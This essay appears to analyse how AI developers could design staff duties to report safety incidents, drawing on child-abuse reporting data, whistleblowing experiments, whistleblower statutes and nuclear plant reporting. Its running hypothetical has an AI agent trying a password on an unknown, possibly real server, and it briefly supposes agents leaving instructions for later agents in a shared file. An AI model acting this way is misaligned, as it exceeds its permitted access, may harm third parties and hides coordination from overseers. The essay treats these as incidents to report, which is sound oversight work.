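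The state's telephone hotline received more calls than its staff could handle. An audit found that they failed to answer 41,990 calls in 2015, or 22% of the total, as Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017) reports. If serious calls were as likely to go unanswered as trivial ones, callers would have had to make 28% more serious calls to offset the loss. This is a real example of the hypothetical "anything odd" rule, except that some callers presumably tried again.

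Many of the extra reports were never confirmed. Hixenbaugh, Khimm and Philip (2022), in *Mandatory Reporting Was Supposed to Stop Severe Child Abuse*, concluded that the changes had strained the system and led to more unsubstantiated reports against poor families. According to Taylor English's *Pennsylvania’s mandated reporter law increased reports but not detection*, school staff filed more reports from 2015 to 2019 than any other group with a duty to report, and investigators confirmed the smallest share of theirs.

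Figures for the worst cases are more encouraging. Open Minds' *Pennsylvania Reports 50% Rise In Child Abuse Deaths & Near Fatalities* (2019) gives the number of deaths and near-deaths that people reported as possible abuse.

| | 2014 | 2016 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as possible abuse | 156 | 235 | 79 |
| Confirmed as abuse | 88 | 127 | 39 |
| Share confirmed | 56% | 54% | 49% of the additional reports |

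Investigators confirmed about half of the extra reports, nearly the same share as before, so the extra reports were not mostly false alarms. One likely reason is that a death or near-death is hard to overlook or mistake for something trivial. A broader duty may therefore add useful reports of extreme events but mostly false alarms about ambiguous ones.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the new duty. Confirmed cases would rise under a broader definition of abuse even if nobody reported anything new, and the true number of deaths may also have changed. Pennsylvania introduced an electronic case system in 2015 that made reporting faster. Some officials attributed part of an earlier rise in reports to the intense coverage of Sandusky's trial, according to *Bucks, Montco seeing big uptick in child* (2015), a local newspaper article.

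Extending the duty to more people can discourage those who know most from reporting. Penn LDI's *Preventing child abuse* describes research on states that require every adult to report. Members of the public made more reports in those states, and investigators were less likely to confirm them. Some professional groups made fewer reports, although investigators usually confirm more of theirs. An AI developer that imposes the same duty on everyone from researchers to office staff should check whether the researchers still report as much as before.

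### How a developer could measure its own rates

To estimate how much staff miss, a developer could have specialists read a random sample of the observations that nobody reported. In the invented example, a judgement trigger leaves 939 unreported observations, 8 of them serious. If the specialists read 100, there is a 41% chance that they find no serious cases. Managers could then wrongly conclude that staff miss nothing.

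A more efficient method is to plant realistic logs of serious incidents among the real ones and count how many staff report them. The developer should tell staff about this in advance so they don't feel tricked, and should keep the planted incidents from reaching regulators. It could also give one group of staff a list of what to report and ask another to use their judgement, to compare the two triggers directly.

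Even this takes more than a few tests. If staff reported 12 of 20 planted logs, their true reporting rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they reported 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%, enough to show that staff using their own judgement would catch more than the invented list does.

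## How does the trigger affect whistleblowing?

An AI developer whose staff leave too many serious cases unreported could order them to report. Researchers have used surveys and laboratory games to compare such orders with fines, rewards and legal protection, but none of this research concerns AI companies.

### Does ordering people to report work?

In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. Participants imagined discovering fraud by their employer. The facts stayed the same, but the law varied: it could protect people who report, impose a duty to report, fine people for silence, or pay a low or high reward for reporting.

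The law made little difference to participants who already felt strongly that they should report. Those with weaker motivation were most willing to report when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. In some cases a reward led to less reporting, which fits the theory that payment can crowd out a moral motive. Participants also predicted that they would report more readily than other people, so some of them probably overestimated their own willingness.

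Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, consider the differences between legal regimes in that survey too small to settle policy. They add that people's stated willingness to report is a poor guide to whether people do report. So they paid 505 people to play a game in groups of five.

Each player started with 100 points. Player A could keep this equal split or switch to an unequal one that gave A and B 120 points each, cut C to 60, and left D and E at 100. B, C and D learned what A had done, but E, the only player who could punish A by deducting points, did not. B, C and D each decided whether to give up six points to tell E, and the researchers carried out one of these decisions, picked at random.

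Some groups played without any incentive to report. In others, the instructions obliged B, C and D to tell E if A chose the unequal split, with no penalty for disobeying. The remaining groups had a reward for reporting or a fine for silence, set at 10 or 50 points.

| Share who reported the unequal split | All | Gained from it | Unaffected | Lost from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
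| Order, no penalty | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Small reward | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Large reward | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Small fine | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Large fine | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The bare order raised reporting from 33% to 55%, although nobody enforced it. More than half of the increase came from players who had gained from A's choice. (Each figure for a separate type of player rests on only 15 to 18 people, so those figures are rough.)

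Many employees of AI developers own shares in the company, so they are in a similar position to the players who gained. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The players in the game gained only one euro, so a bare order may have less effect on employees who have far more to gain from silence.

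Fines worked best, but the game made them unusually credible because every silent player the researchers picked had to pay. An employer rarely knows who saw a problem and kept quiet. Schmolke and Utikal therefore think rewards are the better option when an authority has no other way to learn of misconduct. Neither their laboratory experiment nor the one in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) showed strong crowding-out, so Feldman and Lobel's warning about rewards may apply mainly to small ones.

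The order in the game had an explicit trigger, since B, C and D knew exactly what A had done. The experiment therefore supports a duty to report listed events more than a duty to report suspicions. Under a judgement trigger, an employee who would rather stay silent can decide that nothing is wrong and feel she has obeyed. An order with that kind of trigger would probably have less effect, but the game did not test this.

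Schmolke and Utikal also ran a second game, with 364 people, that varied who received the report. Of the players who had lost points, 76% would report to someone who had also lost, 44% to someone unaffected, and 41% to someone who had gained. They had good reason to doubt recipients who had gained, who deducted only 8 points from A on average, compared with 62 for unaffected recipients and 73 for those who had lost.

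A developer that skips a safety test releases its product sooner, so an employee who reports the skipped test internally is reporting to the company that benefited from skipping it. Requiring employees to report does not remove this conflict of interest.

### Free to speak, or liable for silence?

A duty to report can protect an employee who speaks up, but it can also make her the person to blame. *Organisational Whistleblowing Policies* (Tsahuridu and Vandekerckhove, 2008) describes two extreme views of what whistleblowing laws and policies are for. On one view, they let employees follow their conscience at work. On the other, they are a management tool that controls employees, protects the organisation from them and makes them liable for its ethics.

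Suppose the invented engineer reads the log of the agent that tried a password on an unknown server and wrongly decides that the server is fake. After the server's owner complains, her company could announce that its policy required a report and that one employee failed to make it. That would draw attention away from the managers who connected the test environment to the internet.

An explicit standard makes this kind of blame easier to prove, since the log shows the address and the list shows that she should have reported it. But she is safer when the event is not on the list. Under a judgement trigger based on her actual belief, the company would have to show what she was thinking. A test of what she "ought reasonably" to have suspected is the riskiest for her, because almost any log looks suspicious once the outcome is known.

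Deadlines can also deter whistleblowers, many of whom hesitate for weeks or months. If the rule gives staff twelve hours, an engineer who decides after a month can't report without admitting she broke it, so she may never report. If she does, an employer that wants to get rid of her can cite the delay without mentioning what she reported. A developer could remove much of this risk by promising not to discipline anyone for a late report unless they delayed in order to hide something.

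### What moves whistleblowers

Most well-known whistleblowers appear to have had a moral motive. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. At least 26 of the 30 people (87%) appeared to have a moral motive, usually alongside other motives. At least a third had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive, although few of them could have claimed an official reward.

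The motives that Beri and Baker recorded do not include a duty to report, so their cases can't show how often one made a difference. They do suggest that a duty would add little for people like these, who spoke up anyway, often to their own harm. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% damaged their careers (the ranges reflect cases where the facts are unclear). Feldman and Lobel similarly found that the law hardly affected their most motivated participants.

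The sample has serious gaps because it contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded and whose fame made them easier to find. Colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and kept silent are the people a duty might prompt to report, but they rarely appear in public records.

In these cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. An employer that does not act on an internal report therefore risks the employee taking it to an outsider, such as a newspaper, whichever trigger prompted the report.

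### What the laws protect

The most important protection for staff at frontier AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of any law or regulation to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. She needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and sensible mistake. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report is protected even if the recipient already knew about the problem.

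Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report a danger that involves no violation of the law. Suppose a company releases a model even though tests show that it can help someone make a biological weapon if the user gets around its safeguards. An employee who warns the government has no protection under this section unless the release violates a law or regulation.

SB 53 partly fills the gap, but only for staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. An engineer who tests agents for dangerous behaviour probably belongs to this group, but a colleague who runs the payroll system and happens to see her log does not and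 would have to rely on section 1102.5.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many grave dangers. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the harm must come about in one of the specified ways. When SB 53 was still a bill with a threshold of 100 people, the Institute for Law & AI gave the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on attacks with conventional explosives. Conventional explosives were not among the specified ways and still aren't, so the example remains excluded even though the threshold is now 50.

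SB 53 does make retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show only that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for these employees and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

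At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report what they reasonably believe is an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". Vulnerabilities are lapses that could let outsiders steal or hack AI technology. Violations include breaches of federal law on AI and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. The bill sets no threshold of 50 deaths, and it would protect people whether or not they have a safety job.

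Another federal proposal could weaken the state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's office told Broadband Breakfast that a pending package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress displaced SB 53 without passing Grassley's bill, staff could lose the narrow protection for reports of catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 should survive because it applies to all employers and does not regulate how companies build models.

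The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches in listed areas of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The directive's definition of a breach includes lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. An employee is therefore protected if she reports that her company is following the wording of a safety rule while defeating its purpose. The directive protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public faces an imminent danger.

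| Law | Whom it protects | Subject of the report | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violation of any law or regulation | Reasonable cause to believe |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerability, breach of federal AI law, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Reasonable belief |
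| EU directive | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breach of listed EU law, or conduct that defeats its purpose | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in Illinois | Among other things, a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety | Good-faith belief |

These laws treat the engineer's log differently. Under section 1102.5, she could argue that trying a password on a stranger's server may violate computer crime law. One failed password is far from a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would protect her only if the company had also broken SB 53, for example by ignoring its own published framework. The federal bill would probably protect her once the company learned that its agents were attacking real servers and did nothing.

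*A Public Calling for Private Employees* points out that whistleblower protection is also strongest for employees who report wrongs that hurt shareholders, such as securities fraud or embezzlement. An employee has weaker protection when objecting to something profitable but harmful to the public, as the early launch of an unsafe model would often be.

Confidentiality agreements also make whistleblowing harder. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can use broad agreements to get around a whistleblower statute unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If a danger involves no suspected violation, an engineer may have to describe it without revealing how the model works.

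### When the duty is wider than the protection

A good trigger for reporting and a good test for whistleblower protection can require different levels of confidence. If a missed break-in is 100 times as bad as a wasted hour, the engineer should report even a 1% chance that the server was real. But someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of a violation doesn't believe there was one, and a court could easily find that she had no reasonable cause to believe there was.

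OpenAI creates this mismatch by asking staff in its policy to report conduct that "might violate" the rules. The company promises not to retaliate, but a statute might not protect an employee who relied on that promise. SB 53 has a smaller mismatch. Its anonymous channel is open to anyone in the protected class who believes in good faith that there is a problem, but its ban on retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause for that belief.

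A legislature could close the gap by protecting any honest report that the employer's policy required. None of the laws in the table does so expressly.

Looser protection also has drawbacks. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) found in a laboratory experiment that protection led to more reports of misbehaviour, but did not improve detection and deterrence as their theory predicted. In another version of the study, they compared protection that depends only on the whistleblower's belief with stricter protection that depends on facts. Belief-based protection led to more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

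Reports are easier to check under an explicit standard, which is a reason to prefer one where possible. The claim that "the agent connected to this address at 02:14" can be checked easily, while the claim that "the team is being reckless" could take weeks to investigate. When a claim is easy to check, it wastes little time if it is false and is hard to ignore if it is true.

### When reporting is part of the job

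Some American courts have held that the law protects an employee less when her employer required the report. They reason that an employee who reports a problem as part of her job has not blown the whistle. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech".

The best-known case is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo warning that the police had obtained a search warrant with a misleading statement. He said that his superiors then punished him. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

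*Garcetti* doesn't apply to private companies, but courts have used similar reasoning in cases involving them. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a personnel director warned her employer that it might be breaking the law on overtime pay, and lost her job soon afterwards. A federal appeals court denied her protection against retaliation because checking compliance with that law was her job, and she had never gone beyond that role to take a position against the company. Other courts have refused to extend this "manager rule" to complaints about discrimination.

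The courts reasonably worry that if every report by a compliance officer were protected speech, an employer could hardly dismiss a bad officer without a lawsuit. But the rule gives the least protection to the people most likely to find a problem.

If an AI developer requires all its employees to report safety concerns, every safety report could become duty speech, meaning speech that is part of the employee's job. The engineer might have been a whistleblower if she had reported the log on her own initiative. If a policy required the report, her employer's lawyers can argue that she was only doing her job. Boles, Eisenstadt and Pacella, in *Whistleblowing in the Compliance Era*, describe a significant gap in legal protection for would-be whistleblowers, even as companies build elaborate compliance programmes and codes of conduct.

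Several statutes close this particular gap:

- California's section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties".
- A federal law of 2020 on money laundering covers staff who report to their employer as part of their job, although its ban on retaliation leaves out insured banks and credit unions.
- Congress restored protection to most federal employees in 2012, after a court had excluded reports made in the normal course of their work.
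- The EU directive's preamble extends protection to people whom the law requires to report, for instance as part of their job.

SB 53 does not say whether it protects reports made as part of the job. But its protection for reports of danger covers only people responsible for handling safety risks, and it includes their reports to superiors. If a court excluded reports made as part of the job, almost none of these people's reports of danger would be protected.

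The problem is therefore small in California for reports of lawbreaking, but larger for staff in states without a comparable statute. They may have to rely on judge-made law, which is hard to predict. In many states, judges protect employees who are fired for doing something the law required. A statutory duty to report can thus strengthen an employee's position, while a duty found only in company policy makes reporting part of her job without letting her argue that the law required it.

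### Should the law protect reports of policy breaches?

The case for an explicit standard would be stronger if employees automatically had the right to report breaches of it outside the company. A 2025 draft report by a California working group on frontier AI seemed to go further, suggesting that where no law had been broken, the state should only protect employees who disclose risks if the company had violated its own policies.

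Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this limit would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". Each new commitment would give employees another way to report the company with legal protection, which a company could avoid by making no commitments. They recommended protecting people who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, as federal law does for government employees, whether or not a policy exists.

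Suppose an AI developer's staff have ten concerns about breaches of company policy, and four of them also involve lawbreaking or a substantial danger. If the law protects only reports of policy breaches, the developer can remove protection from all ten by deleting the policy. If the law also protects reports of lawbreaking and danger, deleting the policy removes protection from only the other six, which are mostly less serious.

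The objection is strong against making a policy breach a requirement for reporting, but much weaker against making it one of several grounds. Bullock and Arnold argue from incentives and give no example of a company that weakened a policy to limit whistleblowing. Companies have other reasons to adopt strong policies, such as reassuring customers, and SB 53 requires the large ones to publish a safety framework anyway.

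California in effect already protects employees who report some breaches of company policy. A large developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects reports of any violation of law. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a test required by its framework can therefore claim protection without showing that anyone was in danger. The fine for breaking the framework already gives the company an incentive to keep it vague, and protecting her adds to that incentive.

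It is harder to decide whether to protect employees who report breaches of unpublished company rules. If any such breach qualified, a company might stop writing detailed staff manuals, which are where the most useful explicit standards belong. Protecting reports of minor breaches, such as a late form, would also make ordinary management difficult. A sensible compromise would protect reports of lawbreaking, substantial danger, and breaches of safety rules, whether or not the rules are published. Employees could then cite a safety rule if one applied and otherwise rely on the danger itself.

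An explicit standard would help a whistleblower considerably, because records usually show whether a required test took place. If she has to judge whether a danger is "substantial and specific", which is a matter of opinion, she must guess what a court will think before she speaks.

### Worried or not, listed or not

Suppose the engineer's company has an explicit standard that requires staff to report any connection outside the approved range. There are then four cases, depending on whether the standard covers an event and whether the event worries her.

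| | She is worried | She is not worried |
|---|---|---|
| **On the list** | The standard helps her prove her case | She must report anyway, and is to blame if she doesn't |
| **Not on the list** | The standard helps the company dismiss her concern | Nobody reports |

When an event is on the list and also worries the employee, the explicit standard gives her valuable evidence. Suppose the agent connects to an address outside the range, and she thinks it belongs to a hospital. She reports it, and her manager tells her to forget about it because a launch is due. The log shows the connection, her report has a date, and the list shows that the company itself considered such events important. If she later goes to the Attorney General, the company can't plausibly argue that no reasonable person would have been concerned.

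However, the connection shows only that the agent did something reportable, not that the company broke a rule. To prove a breach, the employee needs a second rule about what the company must do with a report, such as investigating it within a week. If the company put that rule in its published framework and ignored it, she can report a violation of SB 53. She has a much weaker case if the policy tells staff what to report but doesn't commit the company to acting on it.

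An explicit standard can require an employee to report an event that doesn't worry her. Suppose an AI agent downloads a file from a well-known software library that someone forgot to approve. She thinks this is harmless, but if she doesn't report it, she has broken a clear rule. Months later, her employer could use that as a pretext to punish her for something else. A company that ignores a hundred such lapses and punishes only the one by an employee who has criticised it is probably retaliating. She could use the company's records to show this, if she can get them.

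Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who reports without believing that anyone broke the law or that the public is in danger, because the statutes require such a belief. Retaliation is less likely because her report accuses nobody, but it could still happen if the report delays a launch.

An employee may be worried about something that the company's standard doesn't list. For example, an AI agent might stay inside its approved range but leave instructions for later agents in a shared file, or a team might weaken a test until the model passes while keeping all its forms in order. If the employee reports this, her manager may reply that it doesn't meet the standard. The reply may be correct even though the concern is serious. This may have happened in 2025, when OpenAI decided that a user's violent chats were not "credible and imminent" enough to refer to the police.

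The explicit standard now works against her, because the company can say that experts decided which events matter and left this one out, and that she is substituting her own opinion for theirs. If she reports outside the company, a court may question whether her fear was reasonable when the company's own rules treated the event as unimportant. Her best protection comes from laws that cover dangers as well as breaches, such as the Illinois statute or the federal bill, or from the EU directive's rule on conduct that defeats the purpose of the law.

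Outside whistleblowing is also most likely in this case, because she has a strong moral reason to speak and the internal route has just closed. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who asked for a right to warn the public were in a similar position. A company can make outside whistleblowing less likely by having someone other than her manager review concerns that are not on the list, and by requiring a written answer that addresses the danger itself, not just whether the concern meets the standard.

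A judgement trigger gives the company less excuse to dismiss her report in such a case. If the policy tells staff to report whatever worries them, her manager can't reject the report because her concern isn't on a list, and has to argue that she is wrong about the danger. But the policy's vagueness hurts her if she later has to prove that the company broke its own rules, since a policy with no definite requirements is difficult to break.

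Most observations are neither listed in an explicit standard nor worrying to the employee who makes them, and the employee is usually right not to report them. When not reporting is a mistake, there is no whistleblower to protect, because nobody inside the company knows that anything happened. Finding the problem then depends on monitoring software, or on somebody outside the company noticing an intrusion on their server. An explicit standard at least protects the employee from blame for not reporting something that neither she nor her employer had thought of.

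## Can the two triggers be combined in one workable rule?

American nuclear plants already combine a low reporting bar with an explicit standard. Workers report almost anything that looks wrong, other staff compare the serious problems with a legal definition, and a named executive must tell the government about any that meet it. Plants handle thousands of reports a year this way. But at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate through the reactor's steel lid even though staff had reported warning signs years earlier.

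### How nuclear plants divide the decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to promptly find and correct "conditions adverse to quality" (Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations). These include failures, defective equipment and departures from requirements (NRC, 2009). If a condition is significant, the plant must also find the cause, prevent a repeat and inform the appropriate managers.

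Plants meet it with a corrective action programme. If a technician notices a leaking valve, they write a condition report, and other people decide how important it is. Idaho National Laboratory's *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report* describes identifying such problems as both an "opportunity and responsibility" for employees. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, sets out the usual stages in *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022). The technician's manager checks the report, a screening committee rates it and assigns the work, and a group of more senior managers reviews the result.

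A separate rule, the NRC's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), governs what the company must tell the NRC about faulty safety equipment. It defines a "deviation" as a departure from technical requirements, such as those in the contract for a part. The company must work out whether the deviation could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public.

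| Step | Who is responsible | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the deviation | The company | 60 days from discovery, or an interim report to the NRC by then |
| Inform a director or responsible officer | The company | 5 working days after the evaluation |
| Notify the NRC | The director or officer | 2 days after receiving the information |
| Send a written report | The director or officer | 30 days after receiving the information |

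The first notice could therefore take about 69 days to reach the NRC. That delay is reasonable for a faulty valve in a warehouse but far too long for an AI agent that is attacking other companies.

Part 21 also defines "discovery", which California's SB 53 does not. Under Part 21, a company discovers a deviation when it completes the first document identifying it. This makes the deadline easy to calculate, but the reporting period doesn't start if nobody completes such a document.

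The officer remains personally responsible for the notice even if someone else sends it, and faces a civil penalty for "knowingly and consciously" failing to notify. A plant's operating company can face a penalty even if nobody withheld the notice on purpose. The technician has no duty to notify under Part 21, though anyone may report a suspected defect directly to the NRC.

### Ten thousand reports a year

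A typical American plant may receive 10,000 or more new entries a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023) from NEI, the industry's trade association. That is about 40 per working day. The entries range from a cracked sidewalk to conditions that could make the plant unsafe, and a team of senior staff from several disciplines spends many hours each week sorting them.

Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* puts the cost of this work at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The industry has tried to reduce the burden, for example through NEI's bulletin on cutting administrative requirements, *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*.

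Moving the difficult judgement to specialists does not make it consistent. NEI notes that reviews of an entry can vary with the reviewer's experience and familiarity with the problem. The energy company Xcel built machine-learning models to make screening more consistent, and Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE* gives a confidence score for whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality. EPRI also lists consistency and saved labour among the benefits of automation, but its report was written by a company that sells such software.

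The deadlines limit how long a company may take to tell the NRC about a defect, but a serious case can stay open much longer while the company deals with it. The NRC's *Part 21 Reports* shows a cable manufacturer still updating a case numbered 2024-26-18 in April 2026.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed letting plants choose a different quality assurance framework, so part of this system may soon become optional. Power Magazine's list of the parts of the regulations that the proposal would change does not include Part 21.

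### What went wrong at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the reactor's lid. Boric acid, which the plant adds to its cooling water, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner that wasn't designed to hold back the high-pressure water was doing so.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage to the reactor's lid was preventable. In 1996 an engineer reported that the lid had rust-coloured acid deposits and that the camera could inspect only 50% to 60% of it. The plant closed the engineer's report nearly three years later, partly because it assumed that dry acid would not corrode the hot steel. Nobody had checked the part of the lid that the camera couldn't reach.

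Staff filed more reports in 2000, after finding so much acid that the camera got stuck in it. According to one evaluation, an inspection after cleaning had found no damage, but the task force found no evidence of such an inspection, particularly near the centre of the lid, where deposits remained.

The leak also clogged the building's air coolers, a warning sign that staff came to treat as routine maintenance. Between November 1998 and May 2001 workers cleaned the coolers 28 times, and the engineer in charge opened the next cleaning request as soon as they finished.

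Other problems never entered the system. Managers often assigned the solution to whoever had raised the problem, so reporting meant more work for engineers who were already overloaded. The engineering staff had fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

The plant's quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid in 2000. They had read the condition report but had not watched the cleaning or looked at the lid or the videos.

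A lower threshold for reporting would have done little to prevent this, because staff had already reported the acid. Someone needed to test the assumption that the acid was harmless, and to notice that separate reports could have the same cause. But one plant can't show how often nuclear reporting fails, since problems caught early rarely get a public investigation.

### When two definitions compete

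The NRC also requires operating plants to report certain events, mostly actual losses of a safety function. Suppose a manufacturing flaw disables one of a plant's two emergency pumps. The other pump still works, so there may be no reportable event. But the same flaw could disable both pumps, or pumps at another plant, so it may still be a defect under Part 21.

In 1991 the NRC let plants satisfy Part 21 through their event reports, to avoid duplication. Some plants concluded that they no longer had to report a defect unless it had caused a reportable event. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) found that companies running at least 28% of American reactors followed this practice. Some NRC inspectors read the rules the same way.

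NRC staff also found 24 event reports from a ten-month period that pointed to defects the plants had not reported under Part 21. The NRC therefore knew about these events, but other plants with the same parts might not have learned of the defects. The auditors blamed contradictory guidance and a lack of routine inspections. Seven years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* listed all the audit's recommendations as closed.

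Even specialists disagreed about individual cases. The auditors separately identified 11 event reports describing apparent defects that plants should have reported. NRC engineers agreed about five of them and either disagreed or could not tell about the other six.

An AI developer could make the same mistake as the plants. California's list mostly covers incidents that have already hurt someone. If staff learn to check only whether an incident is on that list, they may stop reporting near misses to their own company.

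### An illustrative rule for an AI developer

The following rule is an illustration, and no AI developer is known to use it. The "intake team" is the group that does the triage.

1. Report these events to the intake team within 12 hours of seeing them, even if you think they are harmless:
   - a copy of model weights outside approved storage
   - an agent's connection or login attempt outside the approved range
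   - a test run without a required filter or monitor
   - a launch without a required safety test
   - a change to a safety test or its pass mark after the results are known
2. Report anything else within 24 hours if you reasonably believe that it could cause serious harm, or that it breaks the law, the safety framework or a safety rule. You may also report anything that merely bothers you.
3. If someone may be in immediate danger, call the emergency line at once.
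4. Someone outside your project will review your report within 24 hours.
5. Nobody may close your report without writing down what they checked and why they closed it, and sending you the reasons.
6. If you disagree, you may ask the executive responsible for safety, and then a member of the Board, for a written answer. You may contact the authorities at any time.
7. The company will not punish you for an honest mistake, whether you reported something harmless or failed to report something serious.

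The list is short enough to remember, and employees can usually check its entries against a record. The clause on reasonable belief covers dangers the list omits. Airlines similarly run a voluntary reporting channel alongside their mandatory one.

The word "could" extends that clause to an engineer who sees only a 10% chance that her agent attacked a hospital. People will still disagree about what "serious" means, so the company should add worked examples.

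An employee breaks this clause only if she actually held the belief and didn't report it. The company will lose some reports from careless staff, but it can't use hindsight to blame them.

The deadlines fit within the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois. An employee's 12 hours and the intake team's 24 leave the company 36 hours to investigate and write to the state. For events not on the list, it has only 24 hours left. The intake team would need someone on duty at weekends.

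### What happens after the report

The intake team should answer to someone who gains nothing from an early launch. The team can close a report, start an investigation or pass the matter to a named executive, who decides whether the company must notify a government. As in Part 21, that executive should remain personally responsible even if someone else sends the notice. If the report is about the executive, it should go to a Board member.

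The team should not hand the repair back to the person who reported the problem unless she agrees. Otherwise, as at Davis-Besse, staff will learn that reporting creates work for them.

Whoever closes a report should cite a fact that someone else can check, such as "The address appears on the simulator's server list, which I checked on 3 March." "The server was probably simulated" is not enough. If nobody can check the crucial fact, the report should stay open with a date for the next review. "This is not on California's list" explains why the company didn't notify the state, but it is no reason to close an internal report.

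Part 21 requires companies to keep their evaluations of deviations for at least five years, including those that found no hazard. An AI developer could do the same and search its closed reports whenever a new one arrives, because odd behaviour that has already been explained as harmless several times deserves more attention than behaviour reported for the first time.

The SEC's rules can require a lawyer to escalate a concern if the chief legal officer's answer is unreasonable. For AI staff, a right to escalate seems better than a duty, because a duty would give the company another reason to blame the employee. But the right would achieve little unless the Board member must address the danger itself.

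The promise not to punish honest mistakes needs exceptions for knowingly false reports and for deliberately hiding a listed event. In the laboratory game on whistleblowing, fines for silence produced more reports than an order without a penalty. By making the promise, the company would give up some of that pressure to report so that employees who made a mistake, or hesitated for a month, could still come forward.

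In the invented example of 1,000 unusual observations, staff would report about 15 of the 20 serious cases under the combined rule, compared with 12 under judgement alone, and would raise about nine more false alarms. This assumes that the list doesn't make staff ignore everything else. If they reported less than about 37% of the serious cases not on the list, they would report fewer serious cases overall than under judgement alone.

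### The engineer's log under the combined rule

The engineer opens the log at nine on Monday morning. The unknown server's address is outside the approved range, so she has until nine that evening to report it. She writes down the basic facts and adds that the server is probably fake.

If the intake team finds the address on the simulator's server list, it closes the report and tells her why. It also adds the address to the approved range, so the next engineer doesn't have to report it.

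If the server belongs to a hospital, the team warns the hospital and checks whether other agents have contacted it. The named executive then looks at the reporting laws. A single failed password attempt that injures no one is not on California's list, so the executive records that the company has no duty to report under SB 53. The internal report stays open until someone finds out how the agent reached the internet.

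If the team cannot identify the server, it should treat the server as real, pause similar tests and set a date to look again. Part 21 similarly requires a supplier of safety equipment that cannot evaluate a deviation to tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it.

If the agent had instead left instructions for later agents in a shared file, nothing on the list would cover it. The engineer would still have to report it if she reasonably believed it could cause serious harm, even if her manager disagreed, and the manager couldn't close the report.

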